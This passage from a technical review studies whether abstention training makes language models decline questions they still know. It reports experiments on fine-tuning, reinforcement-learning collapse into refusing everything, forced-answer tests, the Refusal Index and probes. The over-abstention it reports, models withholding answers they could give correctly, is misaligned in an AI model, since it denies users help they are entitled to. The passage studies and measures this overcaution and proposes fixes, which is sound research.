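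Many answers also survived R-Tuning itself. The R-Tuned model correctly answered about 56% of the known questions without documents, and it declined 68% of them with irrelevant documents. At least 24% of the known questions must fall into both groups, so at least a third of the refusals were on questions that the same model answered correctly without documents. These results don't show what happened to the answers to the 10.5% of known questions that it declined even without documents.

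### Tracing abstention to training examples

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how much abstention a small number of training examples can cause. They fine-tuned four models on 64,000 general instruction examples and used influence functions, which estimate how giving an example slightly more weight in training would change a chosen behaviour. They then selected 1,600 examples with strong estimated effects on abstention, replaced the responses in them with refusals and trained the models again.

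In OLMo2-7B, the largest model, rewriting these 2.5% of the examples raised the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined from 47% to as much as 63%. The share of its refusals that were appropriate fell from 77% to 68%. These figures and the reported accuracy imply that the share of answerable questions it declined rose from roughly 11% to about 25%. Rewriting random examples raised that share to only about 15%. Removing the selected examples or giving them double weight had no consistent effect.

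Refusals increased most on questions with unknown answers or false premises, the kinds Luo and colleagues used to select the examples, and changed much less on questions with missing context. This fits the idea that refusals spread mainly between similar questions. But the study did not check which answerable questions the models knew, so it gives only indirect evidence about known answers.

### Can the same process damage answers?

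A model that doesn't clearly distinguish questions it can answer from those it can't can over-abstain without having lost any knowledge. When asked which city O'Hare airport is in, for example, it could still rank "Chicago" above every other city but rank "I don't know" higher.

The formula for a training step also allows for damage. Training on the Rockford question lowers the score of every word except the target, in proportion to the word's current probability. The score of "Chicago", the model's confident guess, falls the most. Because the activations for the two questions are so similar, it also falls for the O'Hare question, which shrinks its lead over other cities. The O'Hare example counteracts this, and the downward push weakens as "Chicago" becomes less probable for Rockford, so the damage may be slight.

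Two results suggest that fine-tuning does make some answers worse. When Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B without documents, wrong answers to known questions rose from 22% to 34% after R-Tuning, compared with 24–30% after in-context fine-tuning. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 with no "I don't know" targets, its error rate on TriviaQA rose from 33% to 38%. At least 5% of the questions must therefore have gone from right to wrong, although the change of prompt may explain some of these changes.

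Earlier training can matter as well. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests and to decline unknown questions, in both orders. Answers to factual questions became substantially less accurate when the safety training came first, but not when it came second. The study suggests that safety training may broadly suppress responses when abstention training follows it, but the drop in accuracy alone could equally mean that the models lost the answers.

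Neither Zhu and colleagues nor *Purging the Gray Zone* ran a forced-answer test on the tuned models. Their results explain why a model might decline the O'Hare question, but they do not show that it would still answer "Chicago" if it had to choose a city.

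## Can reinforcement learning silence answers while leaving them intact?

Supervised abstention training gives a model a fixed target for every question, whereas reinforcement learning rewards or penalises the replies the model writes itself. Che and colleagues studied reinforcement learning with a rule that deducts L points for an error. Ideally, a model trained this way would answer only the questions above the answer threshold, but Che and colleagues proved that training can push it towards refusing everything. They then produced this collapse in real models and ran forced-answer tests on questions the models had stopped answering.

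### How a gate closes and stays closed

Their analysis splits each reply into a decision to answer and the answer itself. A number v, the gate logit, sets the chance that the model answers:

P(answer) = σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v))

At v = 0 the chance is 50%. It approaches 100% as v rises and 0% as v falls.

Two forces act on v during training. One comes from the reward. If the model's answer would be right with probability p, answering earns on average m = (1 + L)p − L points more than abstaining. Training therefore raises v when m is positive and lowers it when m is negative. The other force, the anchor, pulls the model back towards the starting model. It comes from a penalty equal to β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the model's reply probabilities differ from those of the starting model. The total force on v is

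s(v) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

Here v₀ is the starting model's gate logit, β is the strength of the anchor, and s(v) = σ(v) × (1 − σ(v)) is the slope of the gate, the rate at which the chance of answering changes with v. The slope multiplies both forces, so both weaken as the gate closes.

The next table gives the forces for L = 4.5, β = 0.01 and a starting model that answers 88% of the time. A positive force pushes the model towards answering.

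| Answer probability | v | Slope | Reward force if p = 0.95 | Reward force if p = 0.25 | Anchor force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | +0.18 | −0.78 | +0.005 |
| 0.1 | −2.2 | 0.09 | +0.065 | −0.28 | +0.004 |
| 0.001 | −6.9 | 0.001 | +0.0007 | −0.003 | +0.00009 |

From the first row to the last, the gap between v and its starting value more than quadruples, which alone would strengthen the anchor. But the slope falls 250-fold, so the anchor ends up more than 50 times weaker.

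The KL penalty also does little to discourage the model from never answering. For a starting model that answers 88% of the time, the KL divergence of never answering is ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1. With β = 0.01, the penalty is 0.02 points per question, far less than the model would lose by answering questions it mostly gets wrong. If the divergence were measured in the opposite direction, the penalty for never answering would be infinite, but the standard method doesn't do this.

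### Three conditions for collapse

Fading forces alone do not silence a known answer. For a question the model gets right 95% of the time, both forces in the table push the model towards answering, however far the gate has closed. If every question had its own gate, each gate would settle at v₀ + m/β, which is well above zero for the 95% question and well below zero for one with p = 0.25. Che and colleagues prove that with separate gates and a weak anchor, the model makes the right decision on all questions except those very close to the threshold.

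In the class of models they analyse, collapse requires three conditions together:

1. Answering every question loses points on average.
2. The questions share a limited readout, so the model computes all their gates from the same few adjustable numbers and a confidence signal that can vary only within fixed bounds.
3. Abstaining is an action that the model can choose during training.

The second condition connects hard questions to easy ones. At first, the hard questions push the shared numbers towards abstaining, which closes the gates for easy questions too. To reopen only those gates, training has to make the gates depend much more strongly on the confidence signal. But by then the model answers so rarely that the rewards for easy questions barely affect it.

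Meanwhile, the average reward rises. If the model loses an average of 2 points per question when it answers everything and none when it answers nothing, its average reward rises from −2 towards 0 as it answers fewer questions. Anyone watching only the reward would think training was going well.

### Forced answers from a silenced model

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, and a penalty of L = 4.5, which puts the answer threshold at about 0.82. Che and colleagues built the training mixture from TriviaQA and PopQA to satisfy the first condition. The starting model was right 15–35% of the time on 80% of the questions and at least 90% of the time on the rest. They estimated its average accuracy at about 46% after allowing for correct answers that the automatic grader missed, so answering everything would have lost about 2 points per question.

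The model had to begin each reply with either a symbol for answering or a symbol for refusing, and a refusal ended the reply. This let Che and colleagues read the exact probability of an answer from the model's output. They followed 500 held-out questions that the starting model answered well, and repeated the run with three random seeds.

The forced-answer test sampled 256 answers per question. A question passed if the sample gave 95% confidence that the model's true accuracy on it was above the threshold, which required about 86% of the answers to be correct.

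| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median answer probability, start | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Median answer probability, step 10 | 0.0059 | 0.0076 | 0.0037 |
| Median answer probability, step 8,000 | 0.0000005 | 0.000016 | 0.0000004 |
| Questions passing the forced-answer test at step 10 | 498 | 486 | 495 |
| Questions passing at every main checkpoint | 461 | 433 | 432 |

Average forced-answer accuracy stayed between 94% and 97% throughout, which guessing cannot explain because the questions were open. By step 10, however, the chance that the model would answer a typical question correctly had fallen from about 96% to below 1%, almost entirely because it no longer attempted an answer. Since the model could still answer correctly when forced to, this is a clear case of suppression.

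The model may have lost a little knowledge later in training. Average forced-answer accuracy fell from 96.7% to 93.9% between the third and fourth checkpoints, and between 8% and 14% of the questions failed the test at at least one of the main checkpoints, though some of these were probably borderline cases. But the model was already silent at step 10, when at least 97% of the questions still passed, so a later loss cannot have caused the silence.

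The true forced-answer accuracy was probably slightly higher than reported. Che and colleagues rechecked 3,600 graded answers by hand and found that the grader often rejected correct answers but rarely accepted wrong ones.

### Removing the hard questions' reward

To test whether the hard questions were responsible, Che and colleagues repeated each run with the same random numbers but removed the reward signal from the low-accuracy questions. Those questions stayed in the mixture, and the anchor still acted on them. In these runs, the median answer probability on the 500 easy questions stayed at 1.000 at every measurement for all three seeds.

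The collapse therefore came from training on questions the model often got wrong, which discouraged it from answering even questions it nearly always got right. Neither the rewards for the easy questions nor the anchor caused it. Abstention spreads in a similar way after supervised training, but here the model had no written refusals to imitate.

Che and colleagues also measured both forces directly. At the end of training, the reward gradient, the signal that changes the weights to increase reward, had a measured size of 0 for all three seeds, compared with 108 in a control run at the same step. The gradient from the anchor on the gate was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Both forces had therefore vanished in the silent models, as the formula predicts.

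### A larger model that started answering again

Che and colleagues ran the experiment once with the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. This model already tended to abstain. When offered the choice, it answered only 51% of the questions it could answer, compared with 91% without the choice. Its median answer probability on the easy questions also fell sharply within ten steps and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. In the control run, the median rose from 0.56 to 0.93 within ten steps and then to 1.000.

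Between steps 6,310 and 7,943, the silent model began answering again, and its median answer probability returned to 1.0. The mean reached only 0.65, so many questions still had low answer probabilities, and the lowest half must have averaged 0.3 or less.

The theory predicts a late recovery like this. Even a nearly silent model answers occasionally, and those answers earn points on easy questions and lose them on hard ones. Over thousands of steps, the gates come to depend more on the confidence signal, until the remaining attempts are mostly on easy questions and answering gains more points than it loses on average. The time to recovery grows exponentially with the required strength of that dependence. This might explain why the 1.5B model showed no recovery in 8,000 steps, though one run of the larger model is not enough to show what role size played.

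### Training a confidence report instead

The repair removes abstention from training. The model must answer every question, and a small added component reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. With Y = 1 for a correct answer and Y = 0 for a wrong one, the score is

αY + 1 − (Y − c)²

The last two terms together are a form of the Brier score, which is highest on average when c equals p, the true chance of being right. The expected gradient with respect to c is 2(p − c), which shrinks only as c approaches p. After training, a separate rule withholds any answer whose confidence is below the threshold. Raising the threshold makes the model stricter without retraining.

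The first term rewards correct answers. Without it, the model could raise its score by answering fewer questions correctly. With α = 0 and accurate confidence, a model that is right 30% of the time scores 0.79 on average, while one that is right 10% of the time scores 0.91 because its failures are more predictable. With α = 2, the value used in the experiments, the scores become 1.39 and 1.11.

On the same training mixture, with three seeds, the repaired 1.5B models' coverage rose from 47% to 78–81% and their accuracy from 43% to about 69%. Coverage here includes only questions the model could answer correctly more than 90% of the time, so the repaired models still withheld about a fifth of those answers. Che and colleagues attribute this to the confidence component, which read the model's activations too imprecisely. In a single run at 7B, coverage reached 98% and accuracy 94%. These models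 never went through the collapse, so the results show how to prevent it but not how to restore a model that has already stopped answering.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested TAPS, a method that similarly separates answering from abstaining. They used rewards to train models for accuracy alone, then had a separate confidence estimator decide which answers to withhold. With a probe as the estimator, TAPS's error rate on attempted questions averaged 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's at the same coverage. TAPS had the lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons. Leaving the decision to abstain out of training therefore seems to do little harm, at least on short factual questions.

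### Does it happen with ordinary refusals?

The main experiments used one model family, short factual questions and a training mixture built to produce a collapse, and the model had to decide at the first symbol whether to answer. Most chatbots can refuse in any words and at any point in a reply, but Che and colleagues did not test such refusals. Their proofs also don't fully cover an ordinary language model, in which the decision to answer and the answer itself depend on the same weights. The first condition is not unusual, though. On AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions that uses L = 1, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero when the leaderboard launched in 2025.

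In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar collapse with free-form refusals. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions with rewards of +1, 0 and −1. With batches of 64 questions, the model soon abstained every time and stopped learning. Larger batches reduced the drop in correct answers.

The proposed explanation focuses on the training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of replies to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training favours that reply. If six of eight replies are wrong and two are abstentions, each abstention has an advantage of +1.73 and each error has −0.58. Early in training, the most common groups affecting abstention contained only errors and abstentions, so the model learned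 to abstain before it learned to answer more questions correctly.

Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the size of the abstention reward irrelevant in such groups. The advantages in the example are the same whether abstaining earns −0.9 or 0. This may explain what Zhang, Wang and colleagues found with Qwen2.5-7B. The models answered nearly everything when abstaining earned −1, the same as an error. Coverage dropped abruptly at −0.9 and changed little as the reward rose further to 0.

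In the comparison by Gao and colleagues, training Qwen2.5-7B with these rewards raised abstention on Natural Questions from 32.5% to 83.0% and cut correct answers from 23.0% to 11.9%. They did not force the model to answer, so the drop in correct answers could reflect either suppression or loss. Their own method rewards abstaining only when none of the eight sampled replies is correct, and it begins with a stage that rewards only correct answers on half the training questions. The resulting model answered 26.3% of the questions correctly and abstained on 49.5%.

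### Why TruthRL and TIAR did not collapse

Other models trained with the same three rewards have become more cautious but still answer questions. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them with and without retrieved documents. The table shows their CRAG results as percentages of all questions, with abstentions calculated from the other two figures.

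| Model and setting | Correct, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Abstained, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, with documents | 48.8 → 56.6 | 43.5 → 19.4 | 7.7 → 24.0 |
| Llama 3.1, no documents | 40.1 → 38.7 | 44.5 → 16.3 | 15.4 → 45.0 |
| Qwen2.5, no documents | 30.6 → 24.9 | 48.1 → 8.7 | 21.3 → 66.4 |

Wei and colleagues also found that abstention became more common in groups of replies with no correct answer and less common in groups with at least one. The second trend works against collapse because the model learns to keep answering questions that it sometimes gets right.

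Che and colleagues give two reasons why their results are compatible with TruthRL's. The first is that TruthRL uses L = 1. When a model abstains on nearly every question, GRPO makes any penalty act like a penalty of 1. If a group of eight contains one answer and seven abstentions, the answer's advantage is +2.65 if right and −2.65 if wrong, whatever L is. With L = 4.5, this shifts the threshold being trained from 0.82 to 0.5, but with L = 1 the threshold is already 0.5. This does not explain why TruthRL's models avoided collapse, because Che and colleagues' main experiment did not use GRPO and the model still stopped answering.

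Their second reason is that the training questions may not have met the first condition, particularly when the model had documents. The CRAG results partly fit this. With documents, Llama began with more right answers than wrong, so answering gained points on average. Without documents, both models began with more wrong answers than right, and both abstained much more after training.

But the first condition cannot explain every mild result. In the experiments by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, the two Qwen models would have lost more than half a point per question at L = 1 if they had answered every PopQA question. After TruthRL they still attempted about a fifth of the questions and got about 70% of those right. Perhaps the second condition did not hold instead. These models reasoned in writing before answering, which may have helped them separate easy questions from hard ones well enough to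 keep answering the easy ones. This is a guess, since the study did not test how the models decided which questions to answer.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) modifies TruthRL to account for how difficult each question is for the model. It calculates p̂, the share of attempted answers in a group that are correct, and adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of every abstention. If three of four attempts are right, the advantage falls by 0.5; if only one is right, it rises by 0.5. Training therefore discourages abstaining on questions the model usually gets right and encourages it on questions the model usually gets wrong.

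On AbstentionBench, a collection of answerable and unanswerable questions, the modified method, TIAR, scored higher than TruthRL for the quality of Llama's abstentions on 17 of 31 datasets. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 72.6% for TIAR and 72.7% for TruthRL. The difference between the methods is small and comes from a single run of 20 training steps. The benchmark also doesn't identify which questions the starting model knew, so the score cannot show whether TIAR withheld fewer known answers.

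TIAR might help prevent a collapse, but it could do little to reverse one, because it can calculate p̂ only if the group contains at least one attempted answer. If a model attempts an answer with a probability of 0.001, more than 99% of groups of eight replies contain only abstentions. All the replies in such a group earn the same reward, so neither TruthRL nor TIAR provides a training signal.

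## Do withheld answers return when the model is asked again or told to answer?

If a model abstains in almost every sample, a researcher looking for lost knowledge has hardly any answers to grade, which is the same problem TIAR has. The researcher can draw more replies to the same prompt, change the instruction that invites abstention, or require an answer. Each test affects the chance that the model attempts an answer differently.

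| Test | Chance of an attempt | Why it can miss a stored answer |
|---|---|---|
| More replies to the same prompt | Unchanged | The model may abstain every time |
| Different abstention instruction | Can rise or fall | The model may abstain whatever the wording |
| Required answer | Close to 1 if the model complies | The new prompt may disturb the answer, or the model may still refuse |

### Drawing more replies

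Chern, Hu and colleagues (2024) used resampling in their honesty benchmark, *BeHonest*, to estimate what nine ordinary chat models knew. They first took one greedy answer per question and counted the question as known if that answer was right. If the model got the question wrong or declined it, they drew twenty more replies at a temperature of 0.7, which makes word choices moderately random. They counted the question as potentially known if more than 25% of those replies (at least six) were correct.

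For 4% to 12% of the known questions, depending on the model, the greedy answer missed the correct answer but resampling recovered it. Most of these misses were probably wrong answers rather than refusals, because the prompts did not invite the models to decline and they seldom did.

Passing this test is fairly good evidence that a model has some knowledge of the answer. A question that the model gets right 10% of the time passes only about 1% of the time. But the standard is loose, since a question that the model gets right 30% of the time passes 58% of the time, and few people would call a 30% success rate reliable knowledge.

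Failing the test means much less, particularly after abstention fine-tuning. If a model attempts a question 30% of the time and is right in 95% of its attempts, only 28.5% of its replies are correct, and the question passes just over half the time. The models that Che and colleagues trained to abstain would do far worse. They answered correctly 94–97% of the time when forced to answer, but in one run the chance of an attempt on a typical question was about 0.6% after ten training steps. At that rate, twenty replies would contain no attempt 89% of the time.

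Dividing the correct replies by the number of attempted answers, instead of by all twenty replies, would help. A model that declines fourteen times and answers correctly six times has been right every time it tried. But six attempts is a small sample, and by the formula from *REIN*, the true accuracy could be as low as 68% at 90% confidence.

### Forcing an answer with a second prompt

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025; not the team behind TIAR) describes a two-pass method that needs only one extra reply per declined question. In the first pass, the model could answer or decline with a fixed word. In the second pass, it received only the questions it had declined, with a prompt that forbade the fixed word and included ten sample questions, all with answers.

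Pan and colleagues marked a reply wrong if it still avoided the question. This suits their purpose of measuring how well ordinary models choose what to refuse. A test for lost knowledge should count persistent refusals separately, because they don't show whether the model still knows the answer.

A prompt that forces a model to answer might also change its answers. Pan and colleagues therefore compared the forcing prompt with four others that encouraged refusal to different degrees. When a model answered a question under both prompts in a pair, its two answers were either both right or both wrong more than 90% of the time.

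That is only partly reassuring, because the check leaves out every question that the model declined under either prompt, and those are the ones that matter here. Agreement is also easy to reach when most answers are wrong. The check used SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, where Qwen3-32B got only 12% of its attempted answers right. Two unrelated sets of answers with that accuracy would agree 79% of the time on whether an answer was right or wrong. Even 90% agreement would allow 5% of the answers to go from right to wrong and another 5% to go from wrong to right. At 12% accuracy, that would mean about two in five correct answers became wrong.

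### The Refusal Index

The two passes sort questions into four groups, according to whether the model declined and whether its answer, forced if it had declined, was right. Pan and colleagues use the number of questions in each group to calculate the Refusal Index, the rank correlation between a model's chance of declining a question and its chance of getting it wrong. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to decline the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if the two chances are unrelated.

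One reply per pass does not reveal either probability, so the method has to infer the correlation. It assumes that each question has two hidden scores, one for refusal and one for error, which follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The model declines when the first score passes a cut-off and errs when the second does. The method finds the ρ that best fits the four counts and converts it to a rank correlation:

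Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2)

On SimpleQA, the index ranged from 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. More cautious prompts changed how often models refused much more than they changed the index, which reflects how well a model chooses which questions to decline.

The index cannot detect lost answers, and losing them can even improve it. Suppose a model declines 500 of 1,000 questions. It answers 350 of the other 500 correctly, and it would get 150 of the declined ones right if forced to answer. Its index is about 0.57. Now suppose that further training erases those 150 answers and changes nothing else. Users would see the same replies as before, but the index would rise to 1, a perfect score, because the model could no longer answer any of the questions it declines.

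### A worked recovery rate

Comparing the tuned model with the starting model can reveal such losses. Suppose the starting model answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the tuned model declines 200 of those 600. If the tuned model gets 150 of the 200 right when forced to answer, the recovery rate is 75%.

The starting model is not perfectly consistent either, and gets 190 of the same 200 questions right when the researcher asks them again. Allowing for this, the recovery rate is 150/190, or 79%, and the shortfall is 40 answers instead of 50. Those 40 are about 7% of the 600 answers the starting model originally got right, whereas the tuned model withholds a third of the 600.

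A gap of 40 is too large to be chance. If we treat the two sets of replies as independent, the 95% range is roughly 27 to 53 questions. But the 40 answers are only candidates for loss, because other things could have produced the same gap:

- The tuned model may have gone on refusing. If 20 of its 50 failures were refusals, it was right in 150 of 180 attempts, or 83%, and the 20 refusals remain unexplained.
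- The forcing prompt may lower accuracy in any model. If the starting model gets only 170 right with that prompt, half of the gap comes from the prompt.
- The grader may reject correct answers that the tuned model now wraps in apologies or warnings.

Trying several forcing prompts will usually recover more answers, but it also gives the tuned model more chances to guess correctly, so the starting model should get the same number of tries. It also helps to force the tuned model to answer questions that the starting model got wrong. Its success on those questions helps estimate how many "recoveries" to expect from luck or from something it learned in training.

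### When low forced accuracy is good news

Without a record of what the starting model knew, a low score on a forced-answer test may only mean that the model declined the right questions. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (Park, Cho and Lee, 2026) splits question answering into two roles. A searcher collects documents, and a generator either answers from them or replies "unknown". During training, the generator earned a reward for answering correctly if the search succeeded and for abstaining if it failed.

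To force answers, Park and colleagues removed the sentence that offered "unknown" as a reply. The next table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over seven question sets.

| Model | Questions it chose to answer | Declined questions, forced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.84% | 10.94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.72% | 12.89% |

Successful training should produce this result. The generator learned to decline when the documents lacked the answer, and a model that has the answer in neither its documents nor its memory will do badly when it has to answer.

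Park and colleagues did not test whether the starting models could answer the declined questions from the same documents. If the starting Qwen3-8B would have got 11% of them right, the trained model has lost nothing. If it would have got 60% right, about four fifths of those answers are missing. A forced accuracy of 10.94% fits both cases. (It is also a little harsh, because the grading required an exact match with the reference answer. When the same model had to answer every question, it scored 47.2% by exact match and 57.4% when another language model judged the answers.)

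Another result from the study suggests a possibility besides suppression and loss. The standard training included examples that mixed irrelevant documents with sufficient ones, so that the generator would not learn to decline whenever the evidence was messy. Without these examples, Qwen3-8B declined more answerable questions during training, and its accuracy was 2.6 points lower on average at test time, when it was not allowed to abstain. Park and colleagues suggest that a generator biased towards abstaining may never learn to use difficult evidence. In that case, its forced answers would be poor even if no stored answers had disappeared.

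### Removing the invitation to abstain

Some abstention depends on a single sentence in the prompt. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they removed the instruction from every test prompt, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. Declining is the only correct response to these questions, so the model no longer declined any of them.

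This doesn't show that known answers would return in the same way, because unanswerable questions have no answers to recover. But it makes deleting the instruction an obvious and easy first test. The generator that Park and colleagues trained also answered readily once the option to reply "unknown" was removed.

Adding a sentence to the prompt can have the opposite effect, even on a model whose weights have not changed. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts stated a scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an error and t for abstaining, which makes t the answer threshold. Some prompts also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the average share of questions on which the models abstained.

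| Prompt | No scoring rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At t = 0.75, the added line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. When the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, abstention fell by 0.8 points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should also make a model more cautious.

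One of the models, OLMo 3 7B, declined 483 of 500 questions when the prompt included the line and a threshold of 0.5. When told never to abstain, it answered 32% of those 483 correctly, so about 155 correct answers were available from the same weights. Most of its other answers were wrong, so answering everything would have been a mistake at that threshold. Moon instead released answers only when the models' own ratings of them, adjusted to match their real accuracy, were above 0.5. Across the 12 models, this method answered 46% of the questions on average, and 71% of those answers were right.

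Poor knowledge of their own accuracy does not fully explain the models' trouble with thresholds. Moon also showed them a candidate answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. The average score was 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

### Does training make stated thresholds work?

There is only weak evidence that training teaches a model to weigh its confidence against a stated threshold. If it did, telling an over-cautious model that errors carry little penalty would get it to answer more often.

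*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza et al., 2026) used rewards to train Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, with thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 in the prompts. In one version, the penalty for an error matched the stated threshold. The trained models answered about 28% of the test questions on average, and raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced that share by only 2.03 percentage points. The reduction was 2.23 points in a control version, where the stated threshold varied but the penalty stayed the same. There was therefore no sign that matching the penalty to the threshold gave better control over how often the models answered.

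The threshold had a much larger effect when Terven and colleagues applied it outside the model. They trained a separate selector to estimate whether each of the original model's answers was right, and released only the answers that scored above the threshold. With this selector, the same change in threshold reduced coverage from about 41% to 21%.

Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 on written examples instead, using about 2,300 TriviaQA questions. When the prompt gave a threshold of 0.5 or 0.9, the target was an answer only if the starting model's estimated chance of being right was above that threshold. When the prompt had no scoring rule, or an instruction never to abstain, the target was always an answer. The tuned model answered 17% of 1,000 test questions at a threshold of 0.3, 31% at 0.5 and 1% at 0.75. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 thus led to fewer answers, even though it reduces the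 penalty for errors.

Training on four thresholds gave a more sensible pattern, with coverage of 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. This was a single run with more training examples, so the additional thresholds may not fully explain the improvement. Still, a tuned model can apparently learn to answer more when the prompt requires less certainty.

### A forced-answer test after supervised tuning

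The version that Moon trained on two thresholds also provides a fairly direct test of suppression. It clearly over-abstained, declining 94–95% of the questions that the starting model had an estimated chance above 0.75 of answering correctly. Yet when told never to abstain, it was 1.5 points more accurate than the starting model on the 1,000 test questions, averaged over three training runs.

The model declined about 99% of these questions at a threshold of 0.75, so nearly all of its forced answers were ones it would otherwise have withheld. Widespread loss of known answers would have lowered its accuracy, so most of them must have survived. Smaller losses are still possible, because a few newly correct answers could offset a few lost ones.

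A more important limit on how far this result extends is that the model practised answering throughout its training, because the training examples included the instruction never to abstain, always with an answer as the target. Most of the supervised methods described earlier have no such examples for the questions that the starting model got wrong. Models trained with those methods may be harder to force to answer, and their answers may have suffered more.

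An instruction that does not mention abstaining, confidence or errors also ended most of the abstention. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question, coverage at a threshold of 0.75 rose from 1% to 93–94%. Coverage also reached 93% in the model trained on four thresholds. Coverage counts all attempts, including incorrect ones, but these results show how easily a change of wording can undo learned abstention.

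### Can a filter bring the answers back?

As Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out, abstention training usually fixes a model's coverage, the share of questions it answers, whereas users can adjust the strictness of a selector like the one Terven and colleagues trained. Such a selector may also seem able to make an over-cautious model answer more.

The difficulty is that a selector can only release or withhold answers that the model has written. If a tuned model answers 300 of 1,000 questions and replies "I don't know" to the rest, a selector can reduce the 300 to 200. It cannot increase them to 400, because the other 700 replies contain nothing to release. Lowering the selector's threshold to zero would still leave coverage at 30%. (The main version of R-Tuning is an exception, because its abstentions include an answer.)

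Someone would have to force the model to answer all 1,000 questions and then apply the selector to its answers. If the training only suppressed the answers, this should restore much of the lost coverage while still withholding some guesses. If the training damaged them, there would be fewer correct answers to select.

It would also need questions with known answers to set its threshold properly, and these should resemble the questions users ask. When Moon adjusted the untuned models' self-ratings using TriviaQA and applied them to PopQA at a threshold of 0.75, the models answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than if they had always abstained.

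### What a failed prompt proves

A prompt meant to force an answer can fail even when the model still knows the answer. Someone who tested Moon's tuned OLMo 3 only with different thresholds might conclude that most of its answers were inaccessible, even though telling it to be brief makes it attempt nearly all of the questions.

If the fine-tuned model refuses again when asked again or told to answer, that is no evidence that it has lost the answer, because it didn't attempt one. A wrong answer is some evidence of loss. It is stronger evidence if the model before fine-tuning answers correctly with the same prompt, and if the fine-tuned model also fails with other wordings.

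Suppose the starting model gets a question right 95% of the time under a forcing prompt, but the tuned model attempts it ten times with that prompt and is wrong every time. The tuned model's success rate with that prompt is then at most 21%, at 90% confidence, so something besides its willingness to answer has changed. The stored association may have weakened or vanished. It may also be intact but no longer reach the output, in which case a user who can only change the prompt still can't get the answer.

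## Do the model's internal states still mark the answer as known?

The model's activations may still contain traces of an answer that no prompt elicits. Researchers can probe for a general signal that the model can answer the question, or for the content of the answer. Finding the content is stronger evidence that the model still knows the answer.

### How to train and score a probe

Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SCIURus*, trained probes for the general signal. They sampled 32 answers to each question and recorded the share that were right. They also saved the model's last-layer activations at the final word of the question, before it began to answer. The probe is a logistic classifier that turns those activations into a probability:

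P(model can answer) = σ(w · x + b)

As in GeoDe, x stands for the activations, w and b are the probe's weights and offset, and σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b but does not change the model. If the model answered a question correctly 47% of the time, the probe's target for that question is 0.47. Teplica and colleagues used between 2,048 and 8,192 questions per task and kept a fifth of them for testing.

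The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random known question above a random unknown one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

If a new probe trained on the tuned model succeeds, that is only weak evidence that the original signal survived abstention fine-tuning. Abstention training teaches the model to treat unknown questions differently, so the probe might be detecting a difference that the training created. A stricter test is to train a probe on the starting model and apply it to the tuned model with w and b unchanged. Because this probe was not trained on the tuned model's activations, it can succeed only if the original signal is still there in much the same form.

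If the unchanged probe fails, a new one helps to explain why.

| Probe from the starting model | New probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The signal survives in its old form |
| Fails | Works | The signal has moved, or abstention training created a new one |
| Fails | Fails | The signal is gone, or a linear probe cannot read it |

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that tools built on a base model, one fresh from pre-training, often work on its chat version too, with some exceptions. The only direct test of probe transfer it cites, *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025), found that probes trained on base models could still read information that the instruction-tuned versions refused to give. Instruction tuning, which turns a base model into a chat model, is broader than abstention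 fine-tuning, so this evidence is encouraging but indirect. The signal does not always survive fine-tuning. *SEAT* (2025) found that after ordinary fine-tuning on new facts, a Llama 3 model's activations no longer clearly separated familiar facts from invented ones, and the model answered questions it should have declined.

### Knowledge that never reaches the output

A probe for the content of an answer needs some candidate answers to compare. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, pair every correct candidate with every wrong one and define a model's knowledge of a question as

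K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

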